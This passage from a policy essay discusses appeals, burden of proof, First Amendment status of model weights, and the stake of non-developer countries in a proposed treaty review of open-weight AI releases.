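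An appeal should produce new evidence as well as legal arguments. In the earlier example, a model flagged by the better tests has a 32% chance of being dangerous. A clean result from a second, independent test lowers that to 5%, and another clean result lowers it to 0.6%, which is below the limit. A refused developer would therefore need two clean retests. Different teams should run them with different methods, because tests with the same blind spot would miss the same ability.

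The weights would stay private during an appeal, so an appeal with no deadline could keep a safe model unreleased until it was obsolete. To limit the delay, the treaty could give the review body two weeks to explain its decision in writing and an independent panel 60 days to arrange new tests and rule. These periods are suggestions.

It is harder to decide who should bear the burden of proof. If a reviewer clears a model only when the risk is below 1%, the developer in effect has to show that the model is safe. But Mark and Scher write that if American free-speech law applies, the government must justify a refusal. In the example with weak tests, a model with a clean result has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. Officials could never prove that such a model was dangerous, but they could prove that its risk was above a limit set by law. A treaty should therefore make excessive risk the ground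 for refusal and require the reviewer to show how it estimated that risk.

### Whether weights count as speech

American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", which means stopping speech before it happens. A treaty would not get around this, because the Supreme Court made clear in 1957 that treaties cannot override constitutional rights. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the court's rulings leave the federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. How narrow depends partly on whether weights are speech, which Daniel Bernstein's case over encryption code left open.

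Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein argue in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that such laws can restrict model weights without violating the First Amendment. Rozenshtein had earlier pointed out that people cannot read weights, and the three add that no person writes them either. They say a safety law restricts weights because of what the weights do, and compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. They accept that some rules would go too far, such as a law against AI systems that criticise the government or a safety standard designed so that no model could meet it.

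Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite view. Paradis argues that a language model's weights are data representing a huge collection of human writing, and that its developers choose what goes into that collection. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court treated compiling other people's speech as expression, even when algorithms do the compiling. People can't read a model's weights, but Paradis points out that they can't read the marks on a compact disc either, and the law still protects the music.

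The same ruling has led others to expect the opposite. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* notes that almost every justice doubted whether using AI tools counts as protected speech, at least in that setting.

Whether model weights count as speech affects how much the government has to prove. If they do and the rule depends on their content, judges apply "strict scrutiny", and the government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. If the rule is aimed at what the weights do, an important interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest are usually enough. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights but does protect the algorithms used in training. They still advise lawmakers to assume strong protection and to write clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court into the law.

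On either view, a review is easier to defend in court when it tests a model's actions. A refusal based on whether a model can break into a simulated network would be fairly easy to defend. Testing whether a model can explain how to make a virus is closer to judging speech, and Mark and Scher expect that courts might apply strict scrutiny. They think the government could still win. In 2010 the Supreme Court let it ban training terrorist groups in law without proof that an attack was imminent.

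In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the First Amendment status of weights unclear but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. That seems the safest course for a treaty too. A fair appeal needs most of these protections anyway, and adding them at the start would be far less disruptive than having an American court strike down the review after other countries had begun to rely on it.

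### Countries with no developer of their own

Most countries have no company that could submit a leading model. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* names open-weight developers in the United States, China and France, and predicts that people everywhere will adopt the best models wherever they come from. Governments without a developer would have no models of their own to defend, but their citizens would suffer if a review wrongly approved a model or wrongly blocked one.

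If reviewers wrongly block a model, countries other than the developer's home state lose a model they could run on their own machines. They might have to rent a closed model instead, which a foreign government could cut off, as Washington did to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. Wrongly clearing a model could harm these countries more than the home state if their hospitals and banks have fewer people to repair weak systems.

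The Washington Examiner article argues that if the United States restricts its open models, countries that want AI under their own control will build on Chinese ones. This is a strong objection to a purely American rule, but it would matter much less under a treaty that held Chinese models to the same standard. If China did not join, blocking the release of an American model might do little more than lead other countries to use a Chinese one.

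Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would at first decide for everyone. A release review should give other members seats on its council and let any of them appeal against a refusal. These members have no leading AI company of their own to protect, and both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals could harm them, so they have reason to weigh one risk against the other. They would pay little towards developing the models, so they might be too eager to approve free ones. But a government that expected its own hospitals to be among the first targets would have good reason to be careful.

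These countries would also value some models differently. Few of their universities or health ministries have enough chips to run Kimi K3, so the countries would lose little directly if reviewers refused it. They could lose much more if reviewers refused a small model that runs on an ordinary laptop, and a reviewer who estimated *B* from the developer's expected sales would miss most of that loss.
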